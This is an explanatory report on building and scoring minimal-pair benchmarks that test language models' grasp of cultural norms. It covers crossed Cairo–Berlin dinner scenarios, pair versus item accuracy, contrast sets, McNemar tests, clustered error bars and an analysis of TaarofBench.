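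These scores are old and don't show what current models can do. The "minimal pairs" were also minimal only compared with the other stories. On the researchers' measure of edit distance, where 0 means identical sentences, the two actions in a pair were 0.46 apart on average in that test set and 0.85 apart in its training set. Writing one version as an edit of the other gives a closer match than picking the closest pairs from an existing collection.

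Editing the action can also test whether a norm applies. Yerukola and colleagues pair a picture of a plate decorated with four koi fish, given as a gift in Japan, with a picture of a plate decorated with three. The Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death, while the gift with three fish neither follows nor breaks a norm. About 85% of the pairs in their benchmark contrast a culturally meaningful picture with a neutral one, and 14.6% contrast following a norm with breaking one.

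#### Changing a circumstance

A circumstance edit leaves the judged action unchanged, so a model can't infer the answer from the words that describe the action. But isolating the circumstance that matters is difficult. In the Chinese example, the home and the restaurant differ in who pays as well as in place, because the diner pays at the restaurant. A strict pair would keep Sam at the restaurant and change only who pays. The travel article covers only a guest at a home and a paying diner at a restaurant, so the designer would have to ask people in China what a guest should do at a restaurant when somebody else is paying.

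#### Changing the country

Changing a scenario's country can take as little as one word, but many scenarios no longer make sense in the new country. Branco and colleagues found a BLEnD question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

Banerjee, Madi and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *MiSCHiEF*, a benchmark of minimal pairs of images and captions. For captions in which only the country changes, their instructions rule out activities that would make no sense elsewhere, such as Vietnamese water puppetry. Other captions change a cultural item, so a person wearing a Kente cloth becomes a person wearing a poncho.

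Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the captions. An image model then drew a picture for one caption and edited that picture to fit the other, which kept the rest of the scene the same. The researchers checked the pictures by hand, had faulty ones edited once more, and discarded any that were still wrong. The cultural part of the benchmark has 279 pairs.

The results show why a test needs mismatches as well as matches. One of the five models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, said that every caption fitted every picture. It scored 100% on matching combinations and 0% on mismatched ones. GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, chose the right picture for a caption 93% of the time and the right caption for a picture 86% of the time. When it had to match both captions to both pictures at once, it succeeded only 57% of the time. (The paper puts chance on that task at 25%, but a model that assigns each caption to a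 different picture has only two options and would be right half the time by guessing.)

Banerjee and colleagues also report that choosing a caption is easier for models than choosing a picture, but on the cultural pairs this was true of only one of the five models.

*MiSCHiEF* tests whether models recognise clothing, food, festivals and places, but not whether they can tell if anyone in the picture has behaved properly. A designer of norm scenarios can still borrow its method of making one version and editing it to produce the other.

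### Crossing two edits

A model can pass an action pair just through a bias toward one action, as the gift example showed, and a country pair just through a bias toward one country. EWoK, the test of everyday knowledge, addresses this by crossing two contexts, C₁ and C₂, with two target sentences, T₁ and T₂.

In one item, a piano stands in front of Ali, who turns left in C₁ and right in C₂. T₁ places the piano to Ali's right, and T₂ places it to Ali's left. A model that scores how well a target fits a context must satisfy both of these conditions:

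score(T₁ given C₁) > score(T₁ given C₂)

score(T₂ given C₁) < score(T₂ given C₂)

A model that ignores the context gives each target the same score in both contexts, so it satisfies neither condition. A model that ignores the target and prefers one context satisfies only one. When models rate each combination on a five-point scale, Ivanova and colleagues give half a point for either one correct match or tied ratings, so both strategies score 50%.

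#### The plate in Cairo and Berlin

The gift story doesn't cross well, for the reasons given earlier, but the norms about plates are closer to true opposites. Crossing "leaves some rice" and "finishes the rice" with Cairo and Berlin gives four scenarios, with these answers to whether the host would take Sam's conduct as a compliment:

| | Sam leaves some rice | Sam finishes the rice |
|---|---|---|
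| Cairo | Yes | No |
| Berlin | No | Yes |

Every simple shortcut now fails in two of the four cells. The last column of the next table shows what would happen if the answer for finishing the rice in Cairo were also yes.

| Shortcut | Cells it gets wrong | Correct | Correct if finishing is also a "yes" in Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say yes | Cairo, finishes; Berlin, leaves | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
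| Say yes to clean plates | Cairo, leaves; Cairo, finishes | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Say yes to leftovers | Berlin, finishes; Berlin, leaves | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Say yes to Cairo | Cairo, finishes; Berlin, finishes | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Say yes to Berlin | Cairo, leaves; Berlin, leaves | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The two Cairo cells catch a model that applies German manners everywhere, and the two Berlin cells catch the reverse mistake. Combining preferences doesn't help either. Suppose a model adds a score a for the city to a score b for the plate and says yes when the total exceeds a threshold t. To get the two "yes" cells right, it needs

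a(Cairo) + b(leaves) > t and a(Berlin) + b(finishes) > t,

so these four scores must add up to more than 2t. To get the two "no" cells right, it needs

a(Cairo) + b(finishes) ≤ t and a(Berlin) + b(leaves) ≤ t,

so the same four scores must add up to no more than 2t. Both can't be true. A model can pass only if its view of the plate depends on the city. It could still have memorised one guidebook sentence about each country, so the design guarantees less than a deep understanding of hospitality.

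#### Why a merely permitted action spoils the fourth cell

The argument depends on all four answers being firm, and the answer for finishing the rice in Cairo is doubtful. Scroope recommends leaving some food but doesn't call a clean plate rude. The journalist's hosts in The Christian Science Monitor responded with more food, and nothing in the anecdote suggests they took offence. If the question were whether Sam's conduct is acceptable, many Egyptians would probably say yes whether he finished the rice or left some.

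Three of the four answers would then be yes, and the scores of several shortcuts would rise to three out of four, as the last column shows. A model could also get all four right by combining a slight tendency to rate leftovers as rude with a general tendency to be more lenient about Cairo than Berlin, even if it had learned nothing about Egyptian custom.

This is why the story asks about a compliment. The journalist's account supports a "no" for Egypt, because an empty plate suggested that the host had provided too little. Some Egyptian hosts may still read it as praise for the cooking, so the designer should ask people in Egypt about this cell before relying on it. If they disagree with each other, another norm would be better.

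The choice of the other country can cause the same problem. Islands' *Avoid This Common Dining Blunder While Traveling In Europe* lists Germany among the countries where diners should finish their food, but says Americans rarely hesitate to leave some. Moving the Berlin stories to Boston would therefore weaken the contrast.

### How small an edit can be

Small edits leave fewer words that can give away the answer, but they can also make the norm hard to see. If Sam leaves three grains of rice, a German host won't mind and an Egyptian host may not notice. If Sam leaves half the rice, an Egyptian host may conclude that the food was bad. "Some rice" could mean either amount, so "a few spoonfuls of rice" would probably be safer. The right edit is the smallest one that people from the culture still think changes the answer.

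Small changes also seem to make the task harder. Yerukola and colleagues made some picture pairs by editing one picture, for instance by turning a red envelope yellow, and others by generating two pictures separately. The three leading models they compared did worse on the edited pictures. The researchers suggest that separately generated pictures differ more visibly, which makes the behaviour easier to identify. But two other models, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B, did slightly better on the edited pictures before any extra training.

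A grammatical edit can still produce an odd scene. Ivanova and colleagues filled sentence templates with interchangeable names and objects, and in one resulting scenario a cooler was inside a car, where Chao could not see it. This would be reasonable for a small object in a closed box, but a cooler is large and cars have windows. Participants noticed, and their ratings did not match the intended answer.

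In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark with a cultural section, annotators check whether each scenario is realistic and free of errors about places, products and prices. They also check whether the sensitive point is a single subtle detail within a larger task. This second requirement can make realism harder to achieve, because a detail included only to test a norm can easily look planted.

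### What goes wrong when models write the items

A language model can quickly turn one norm into many scenarios. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write up to three for each norm: one where the relevant action hasn't happened yet, one where somebody follows the norm, and one where somebody breaks it. The first suits role-play, and the other two suit a judgment test. Their set covers 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, and 340 of those norms have all three versions. The set is training data, so the versions only need to share a norm, but someone designing a paired test would also have to match the wording.

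Automatic checks and a second model can remove some bad items, but the second model may make the same mistakes about a culture as the model that wrote them. In *NormViz*, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and editing instructions, and two automatic filters removed pictures that didn't fit them. People from the 16 countries then examined the remaining 8,456 candidate pairs and kept only 3,272.

Not every rejected pair reflected a cultural error, since some pictures still didn't match their descriptions. Yerukola and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to pair each meaningful picture with a neutral one, but in 14.6% of the surviving pairs, annotators saw cultural meaning in both pictures, with one following a norm and the other breaking it. In these cases the model had apparently failed to produce a neutral alternative.

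Model-written items may also be too easy for models. Ivanova and colleagues considered using a language model to fill their templates, which would have produced less peculiar sentences. They left this for later work because it could inflate models' scores.

### Checking the labels with people from the culture

*NormViz* could reveal GPT-4o's mistakes because three annotators labelled each pair and were free to disagree with the intended answers. The researchers kept a pair only if a majority agreed on each label, the two labels differed and the annotators confirmed that both pictures concerned the same norm. In *VideoNorms* (2025), a benchmark of video clips, annotators instead confirmed or corrected labels that a model had proposed. This is faster, but people who see a plausible label may be inclined to accept it.

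Researchers define membership of a culture differently. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark on spotting cultural errors, required annotators to have spent at least half their lives in the country and to know English and the country's main local language. Miao and colleagues required annotators to have lived there for five of the past fifteen years. *VideoNorms* considered residence, first language and whether annotators saw themselves as belonging to one culture. For the plate scenario, recent residence probably matters most, because somebody who left Egypt at ten may know only how children should behave at dinner.

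A screening test removes careless annotators, but if its samples are contestable, it also removes people who disagree with the designers. Yerukola and colleagues admitted only annotators who labelled at least four out of five sample pairs correctly, and tried to avoid this problem by choosing unambiguous samples.

Annotators should also say whether a norm is still current. *XL-SafetyBench* uses a five-point rating of how strongly people would react to a breach, and the lowest score covers norms that people no longer observe. A low rating would be a reason to drop a plate story even if everyone agreed on the traditional rule.

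Finally, people who did not help build the set can check it. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, had three Korean researchers who had not worked on it rate 110 items, to make sure that the items reflected real Korean concerns and were not artifacts of the models that generated them.

People sometimes reject a correct label. The participants in the EWoK study were all US residents, and many accepted a story in which a bakery north of Chao ends up south of him after he turns around. The researchers could overrule them because compass directions don't depend on which way somebody faces. The designer of a cultural test has no such fact to rely on, so if most Egyptians reject the answer about Sam's plate, the answer is wrong. If Egyptians are split, the designer faces the harder question of whose view should count.

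### Testing the finished set for leaks

In a crossed set, you can repeat the earlier test by hiding the city instead of the action. The Cairo and Berlin versions of each story then become identical but have opposite answers, so any consistent rule should again score 50%. A different score could mean that the versions still differ in some other detail, for example because an editor changed the rice to potatoes when moving the dinner to Berlin.

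These tests can't show whether the shared details affect a model. To check this, Ivanova and colleagues produced five versions of their dataset with different names, objects and places. Accuracy varied between versions by up to 7 percentage points for the most sensitive models and by 2 points for people. Models also did worse on longer items, and they did better on items with common words once the researchers controlled for other differences between items.

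A designer could likewise vary the guests and dishes in Sam's dinner. EWoK's templates restrict what can fill each gap, so only an object marked as able to bounce can bounce off a desk. The dishes would need similar restrictions. Pork would be ordinary in Berlin, but Scroope notes that offering it to Muslims is offensive, so a guest in Cairo might leave food on the plate for a different reason.

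## Scoring the pair together to expose shortcuts

A model that labels everything Jun does acceptable will get half the stories right. If a benchmark scores each story separately, that 50% could be mistaken for the score of a model that applies half the customs correctly. The same model scores zero if the benchmark gives a point only when both answers in a pair are right.

Any fixed rule that reads only the shared text gets the same two scores because it must get exactly one version right.

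Suppose a model ignores the stories and guesses "acceptable" with probability q, independently for each story. It is right on a norm-keeping story with probability q and on a norm-breaking story with probability 1 − q. Its average accuracy is therefore 50% for any q, but its chance of getting both right is q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

| Strategy | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
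| Always "acceptable" | 50% | 0% |
| Any fixed rule that reads only the shared text | 50% | 0% |
| Independent guessing, "acceptable" half the time | 50% | 25% |
| Independent guessing, "acceptable" 80% of the time | 50% | 16% |

A pair accuracy well below 25% therefore usually means that a model leans towards one answer.

Grammar benchmarks often instead count a pair as right if the model gives the intended sentence the higher probability, as in BLiMP and *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026). Guessing then scores 50%. Ranking is also more forgiving, because a model that is 95% sure Jun may put the present aside and 90% sure he may open it ranks the two actions correctly even though it approves of both.

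### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied joint scoring to ten existing datasets. (Matt Gardner also led *Competency Problems*, the later theory of word cues.) They start from an ordinary test item, which they call the pivot. Imagine a map of all possible dinner stories on which similar stories lie close together and each has its correct answer marked. The decision boundary is the division of this map into answers, and the local decision boundary around a pivot x is the part of the map near it:

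{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}.

Here x′ is a nearby story, y′ is its correct answer, d is the distance between two stories, and ε is the largest distance that still counts as near. A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood, usually items whose answers differ from the pivot's. Gardner and colleagues gave no formula for d and relied on experts to make small but meaningful edits.

A model is contrast-consistent on a set if it answers every item correctly. When each set is a pivot and one edit that reverses the answer, a model's pair accuracy is the share of sets on which it is consistent.

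Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its original authors, edited items from its test set. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. The researchers then tested a model that was at or near the best of its time. The table shows six of the ten results.

| Dataset and task | Original items | Edited items | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
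| Perspectrum: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb: is a film review favourable? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two pictures? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

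Scores fell on all ten datasets, by between 5 and 26 points. These were older models such as BERT and RoBERTa, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The last column is also hard to compare between rows because the sets differ in size. A model that gets each item right 90% of the time, independently, will get every item right in 81% of sets of two but only 53% of sets of six, about the average size in BoolQ.

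To check whether the edited items were simply harder, Gardner and colleagues took the test themselves on four of the datasets, each answering only items that others had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 3 points on three of the datasets. On Quoref, which asks what expressions such as pronouns refer to, their scores fell by almost 7 points, compared with 15 for the model, so part of the model's drop probably reflects harder items.

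The UD English result comes closest to a pure shared-text shortcut. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program that analysed these sentences got both versions right in only 26 of 150 pairs. If its score on the originals covers the same 150 sentences, as the percentages suggest, it got exactly one version right in 114 pairs and neither in 10. It seems to have decided mostly from the words that precede the edit, such as "demanded talks with". *Competency Problems* reports that many of the verb-preposition combinations in these pairs were strongly associated with one answer in the training data, which may explain this. The same type of program scored 95.7% on a standard test of sentence analysis.

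#### How contrast sets differ from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input edited to change a particular model's answer without changing the correct answer. For example, someone could reword "Jun puts the present aside" repeatedly until a model calls it rude. The edits in a contrast set usually change the correct answer, and the writers make them without looking at any model's output.

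If an attacker keeps only the wordings that a model gets wrong, that model's failure rate on them is 100% by construction, though another model may easily get them right. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process to avoid tailoring their sets to one model's quirks, but thought it acceptable to try a few early edits on a model to see which phenomena deserved attention.

### Two models with the same item accuracy

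Item accuracy limits pair accuracy only loosely. Let R be the share of pairs in which a model gets both items right, U the share in which it gets exactly one right, and D the share in which it gets both wrong. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this notation for reworded logic puzzles, and the arithmetic carries over to minimal pairs. Every pair falls into one of the three groups, and a half-right pair contributes half its items to item accuracy a:

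R + U + D = 1

a = R + U/2.

Since U can't be negative, the second equation gives R ≤ a. Substituting U = 2(a − R) into the first gives D = 1 − 2a + R, and since D can't be negative either, R ≥ 2a − 1. So

max(0, 2a − 1) ≤ R ≤ a.

An item accuracy of 75% is therefore compatible with any pair accuracy from 50% to 75%. For example, two models could each answer 150 of the 200 items in 100 pairs correctly. Model A could get both items right in 50 pairs and one right in the other 50, while Model B could get both right in 75 pairs and both wrong in 25.

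With only two possible answers, a model that fails a pair has either given both stories the same verdict or reversed the two verdicts. Model A's failures are all of the first kind, so it either didn't detect the edit or didn't use it, and may be relying on a shortcut. Model B always changes its verdict after the edit, but in 25 pairs its verdicts are reversed. For instance, it treats leftovers in Cairo as an insult and a clean plate as a compliment, so it seems to have some customs backwards.

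A benchmark can narrow the range of possible pair accuracies by reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of story. If a model gets a share p of the norm-keeping stories and a share k of the norm-breaking stories right, its pair accuracy must lie between max(0, p + k − 1) and min(p, k). A model that accepts every story has p = 1 and k = 0, so its pair accuracy must be 0.

#### Published scores near the limits

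The lower limit also helps in interpreting published results. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, rescored a version of RoBERTa on the Winograd schemas, giving a point only if it resolved both twin sentences correctly. Its score fell from 89.71% to 79.41%. The lowest pair accuracy compatible with 89.71% is 79.42%, so the model was at the limit, apart from rounding. This means it never got both twins wrong. In each pair it failed, it picked the same noun for both sentences, such as the trophy whether "it" was too big or too small.

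Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built a test closer to social norms. Its pairs are in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and many contrast a sentence using a slur against a woman with one condemning the use of that slur. A filter that looks only for the slur must treat both sentences alike. Two simple classifiers tied at 76.7% item accuracy, but one got 62.6% of pairs right and the other 52.8%. The item scores also cover 90 unpaired sentences, which may account for some of the gap. A leading language model scored 100% on both measures, but it had written the test, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat its result as an optimistic ceiling.

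The best classifier's reported scores on the 72 slur pairs are 92.8% item accuracy and 81.9% pair accuracy. These can't both be right if they count the same answers, because an item accuracy of 92.8% implies a pair accuracy of at least 85.6%. Averaging one score over the five rounds of testing and pooling the other could produce the mismatch.

#### How to group a crossed set

The four plate stories can be paired by city or by action. Suppose a model treats leftovers as a compliment everywhere. If the designer pairs the stories by city, the model gets both Cairo stories right and both Berlin stories wrong, for a pair accuracy of 50%. If the designer pairs them by action, so that leaving rice in Cairo goes with leaving rice in Berlin, the model gets one story right in each pair and scores 0%. Requiring all four answers to be right also gives the model 0%, and it lowers the expected score from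 random guessing to about 6%. A benchmark with crossed stories should state which grouping it uses.

### Youden's J and the flip rate

Youden's J is a measure from medical testing that corrects for unequal numbers of positive and negative cases. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing the AI systems that grade other models' answers. If the norm-keeping stories are the positive class, then

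J = (share of norm-keeping stories accepted) + (share of norm-breaking stories rejected) − 1.

J ranges from −1 to 1, and guessing scores zero on average. If 900 stories keep a norm and 100 break one, a model that accepts everything has 90% item accuracy but a J of zero. J is therefore useful for benchmarks without complete pairs. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of NormAd, reports J separately for applicability and conformity.

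On complete pairs, J equals 2a − 1, where a is item accuracy, so it adds no information beyond item accuracy. It also equals R − D, where R is the share of pairs with both items right and D is the share with both wrong. Models A and B both have a J of 0.5, so J doesn't distinguish between them.

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which a model's answer changes between the two versions. Whether a flip is good depends on the kind of pair:

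| Result | Minimal pair | Invariance pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
| Exactly one right | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
| Both wrong | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |

The table is for tasks with two possible answers. If there is a third, such as NormAd's label for stories that neither follow nor break the norm, a model can change its answer within either kind of pair and be wrong both times.

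A flip rate that pools the two kinds of pair has no clear meaning. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports separate pair accuracies for texts on which two moderation rules agree and texts on which they conflict.

Even within one kind of pair, the flip rate can't separate both right from both wrong. Here are the measures for the models discussed so far, on minimal pairs:

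| | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy | J | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Model B | 75% | 75% | 0.5 | 100% |
| Always "acceptable" | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Coin-flipping | 50% | 25% | 0 | 50% |

Model A and coin-flipping have the same flip rate. On invariance pairs, a model can become more consistent while getting fewer answers right. When Jiang and Zhai disabled selected components of a small model, its answers to the original and reworded puzzles matched more often (93% of the time, up from 81%), but its accuracy fell by 5.5 points on the original wording and by 7.5 points on the rewording.

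#### Flips that happen by chance

Many models choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same story can differ. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran a simulated clinical assistant ten times on each of 16 invented patients. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between identical runs, and for six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Turning off the random word choice removed the differences in three of four models that the researchers ran themselves, but the decisions of a model on an outside company's servers still varied between identical runs.

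Suppose a model accepts one version of a story with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂. The expected flip rate is

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] + (p₁ − p₂)².

The part in square brackets is the average rate at which the model gives different answers when an unchanged story is repeated. Only the squared term comes from the edit. If changing Jun's name raises the chance of approval from 50% to 60%, the squared term adds only one percentage point to the flip rate. The name may therefore still have had an effect even if the flip rate is no higher than the background rate.

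In minimal pairs, a model can look competent when its answers change only by chance. A model that ignores the edit and accepts 80% of stories at random will change its answer in 32% of pairs, and half of those changes will be in the right direction.

### Which way the errors go

Half-right pairs can be divided by the kind of error. A model that gets only the norm-keeping story right has accepted both stories, and one that gets only the norm-breaking story right has condemned both. Errors on invariance pairs can be divided in a similar way, by counting answers that go from correct to wrong after the edit separately from those that go from wrong to correct.

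Jiang and Zhai show that average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. They gave models descriptions of people standing in a line and reworded some of the statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original wording and 72% on the rewording, but 278 of its answers went from correct to wrong and 314 from wrong to correct, together about a third of all pairs.

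The exact McNemar test checks whether such a split is more lopsided than chance would produce. It uses only the half-right pairs. Let b be the number in which only the first version is right and c the number in which only the second is. If the model is equally accurate on both versions, each of these n = b + c pairs is as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of a split at least this uneven in one direction:

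p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ,

where m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x pairs from n. (If b = c, p is 1.) For a split of 7 to 1, this gives 2 × (1 + 8)/256 = 0.070, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Yadav and Bhardwaj report a much clearer case, in which their best classifier on the slur pairs spared all 72 sentences condemning a slur but also passed 14 of the 72 that used one. A split of 14 to 0 has a p-value of about 0.0001, so the classifier clearly leaned towards leniency.

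The same test can compare two models on one benchmark. Here b is the number of pairs that only the first model gets fully right, and c is the number that only the second does.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact test too cautious. With up to 100 pairs and a 5% threshold, it gave false alarms less than 4% of the time in every scenario they tried, and about 2% on average, so it also misses real differences. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. For a 7 to 1 split, that probability is 8/256, and the p-value falls to 0.039. Since one version can give a p-value below 0.05 when the other does not, benchmark designers should choose between them before looking at the results.

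A non-significant result doesn't show that a model handles the edit well, because the test measures only the balance between the two directions of change, not how many answers changed. GPT-5-mini's counts of 278 and 314 are close enough to give a non-significant result. Model A would also get one if it wrongly accepted 25 norm-breaking stories and wrongly condemned 25 norm-keeping ones. The total b + c should therefore appear next to the p-value.

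### Counting pairs and norms instead of items

The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy score, √(a(1 − a)/n), assumes that the n answers are independent, but the two answers in a pair are not. Treating the 200 items as independent gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points for both Model A and Model B. Calculating it from the 100 pair averages gives 2.5 points for Model A and 4.3 for Model B. The formula overstates Model A's uncertainty because half its pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, which makes the total vary less. It understates Model B's because the two answers in each pair are always both right or both wrong.

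Several pairs may also test the same norm. If a designer writes ten versions of Sam's dinner with different dishes, a model that doesn't know the Egyptian custom will probably fail all ten. In the extreme case, where a model passes or fails all the pairs for a norm together, 100 pairs based on ten norms carry only as much information as ten pairs, and Model B's standard error rises from 4.3 points to almost 14.

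Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On DROP, the standard error was about three times as large once the calculation allowed for the grouping. Miller's formula multiplies the deviations of related answers from the average and adds up the products, so the error bars widen when related answers succeed or fail together and narrow when they offset each other.

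Resampling the results at random is another way to estimate uncertainty, provided that it draws whole groups. For cultural pairs, this means drawing norms at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs for each norm, recalculating pair accuracy and repeating the process thousands of times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this for any grouping the user supplies. All runs of the same story belong in the same group.

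McNemar's test needs the same care, because it treats every half-right pair as independent of the others. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of errors in medical notes, combines all the results from each consultation before testing. A cultural benchmark could do the same for each norm. That may leave very few cases, but counting the pairs separately would overstate how much independent evidence the benchmark has.

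### What a passed pair leaves open

The main limit, which Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, is that passing a contrast set doesn't show that a model's decision boundary is correct near the pivot, because nobody can label every story there. A model might pass when Sam leaves a few spoonfuls of rice but fail when the host has just offered a second helping. Failing a contrast set does show that the boundary is in the wrong place near the pivot, assuming that the labels are right.

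A model can get a perfect score and still sometimes fail on the kind of pair tested. One that fails 3% of such pairs would still get 100 independent pairs right about one time in twenty. It could also do much worse on different kinds of pair. With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.4 got more than 99% of Jiang and Zhai's puzzles right in both wordings for lines of up to 1,024 people. At 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on the rewording. The method of rewording also changed at that size, so length may not fully explain the drop, but the near-perfect scores on shorter lines did not predict it.

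Joint scoring also doesn't help when each version contains a cue to its own answer. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by removing the two nouns from each Winograd sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". They expected that people couldn't solve these, but RoBERTa still got both versions right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

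## Scenarios that call for ritual politeness and scenarios that do not

TaarofBench tests whether a language model can perform taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, and whether it can tell when taarof would be out of place. Gohari Sadr and colleagues (2025) give the example of an Iranian taxi driver who says at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian passenger takes this as a courtesy and insists on paying. Someone new to the country may thank the driver and get out without paying. Under taarof, hosts also offer food again after a refusal, and people turn down presents before accepting them.

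The benchmark has 450 role-play scenarios. About 70% of them are positive, meaning that they call for taarof, and 30% are negative.

### How the benchmark works

The researchers collected 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references, including Cultural Atlas. They describe each scenario as a tuple, an ordered list with a fixed number of parts:

I = (E, Rᵤ, Rₘ, C, U, A).

The table fills in these parts for the two scenarios with which they introduce their design.

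| Part | Coffee scenario (positive) | Tea scenario (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| E, the environment | An office in Iran | A meeting in Iran |
| Rᵤ, the user's role | Boss | Employee |
| Rₘ, the model's role | Employee | Chief executive |
| C, the context | The boss gets up to pour a coffee. | The meeting is over, and the employee has brought traditional drinks for everyone. |
| U, what the user says | Offers some coffee | Offers a special tea that is traditional in the employee's culture |
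| A, the expected response | Decline at first | Accept, because declining could seem disrespectful |

The model reads the first five parts and writes its character's next line. It doesn't see A, which is for the judge.

Each scenario lasts only one turn, although real taarof can go back and forth several times. To cover more of it, the researchers wrote scenarios for different stages of the ritual. In 43.9% of scenarios the model should start the taarof, and in 25.5% it should recognise a ritual offer and respond, for instance by declining an invitation. In the remaining 30.6% it should answer taarof with taarof, as when two friends both insist on paying a bill.

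The paper's main text gives the number of original scenarios as 100, but its appendix gives 150. If each original has two variants, the appendix must be right, because 150 originals and 300 variants make the total of 450 scenarios. GPT-4 wrote the variants. It could change the people, the place and the words, but had to keep the topic, the setting and the expected response. For example, it turned a friend's offer to pay a restaurant bill into a roommate's offer to buy popcorn at a cinema.

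Five native Persian speakers with backgrounds in language technology, linguistics and social science reviewed all the scenarios but missed at least one error. In one published item, a professor at a university in Iran invites students to a Thanksgiving dinner, though Thanksgiving is not an Iranian holiday.

GPT-4 also judged the responses. It received the scenario, the response and the expected behaviour, and answered yes or no to whether the response met the expectation, so the task didn't require knowledge of taarof's rules. Its verdicts matched human labels on 47 of 50 randomly chosen responses (94%). With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%.

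The judge's question is also narrow. In the popcorn scenario, a fine-tuned model insisted on paying because its friend was "a guest in our home", although the two were at a cinema. The response still passed because it insisted on paying.

### What directness earns

Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra Persian training. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 11 native speakers of Persian, 11 heritage speakers (people with a family connection to the language) and 11 people who were not Iranian.

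The last column of the table gives Youden's J. The last two rows are imaginary models that follow one habit perfectly.

| | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% | 0.73 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% | 0.47 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% | 0.24 |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% | At most 0.35 |
| Always performs taarof | 100% | 0% | 0 |
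| Always direct | 0% | 100% | 0 |

In most of the published negative scenarios, where taarof is out of place, the correct response is to accept something. For example, an employee would like the chief executive to try a tea, or a cooking instructor wants a student to taste a cake. A model that says "Thank you, I'd love some" to every offer gets these right even without any knowledge of taarof. The models' results on these scenarios therefore don't establish that they can tell when taarof is out of place and have trouble only with performing it.

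The human scores support the same conclusion. Non-Iranians scored within 10 points of native speakers on the negative scenarios but almost 40 points lower on the positive ones. (If there were 20 positive and 10 negative scenarios, which fits the percentages, non-Iranians gave 90 acceptable answers out of 110 on the negative ones and native speakers gave 100.) Ordinary directness was evidently enough for most of the negative scenarios.

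The opposite habit would have done even better overall, because positive scenarios outnumber negative ones. A model that always performed taarof, and did it correctly, would score

0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70%.

DeepSeek V3 had the best overall score of the five models, 56.2%. A model that always used taarof would need to perform the ritual correctly only about four times out of five to beat that score.

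DeepSeek's overall score is slightly too high to be consistent with the other results. It got 36.6% of the positive scenarios right, so even a perfect score on the negative ones would have given it only 55.6% overall. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

The overall score depends heavily on the share of positive scenarios. If the proportions were reversed, the always-direct model would score 70%. This doesn't make 70% positive scenarios a bad choice, since the researchers wanted to cover many kinds of taarof.

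### Changing the language, the country and the user's gender

The researchers also deleted "in Iran" from the positive scenarios to see what the models were responding to. This lowered Llama 3's score by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5, but hardly affected the three larger models. Gohari Sadr and colleagues suggest that more powerful models often overlook the country. If so, the larger models' correct answers in English depended little on Iranian custom and may have come from manners common in many places. The results by topic fit this explanation. All five models did best on gifts, where an initial refusal is also customary in Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette, and worst on requests and compliments.

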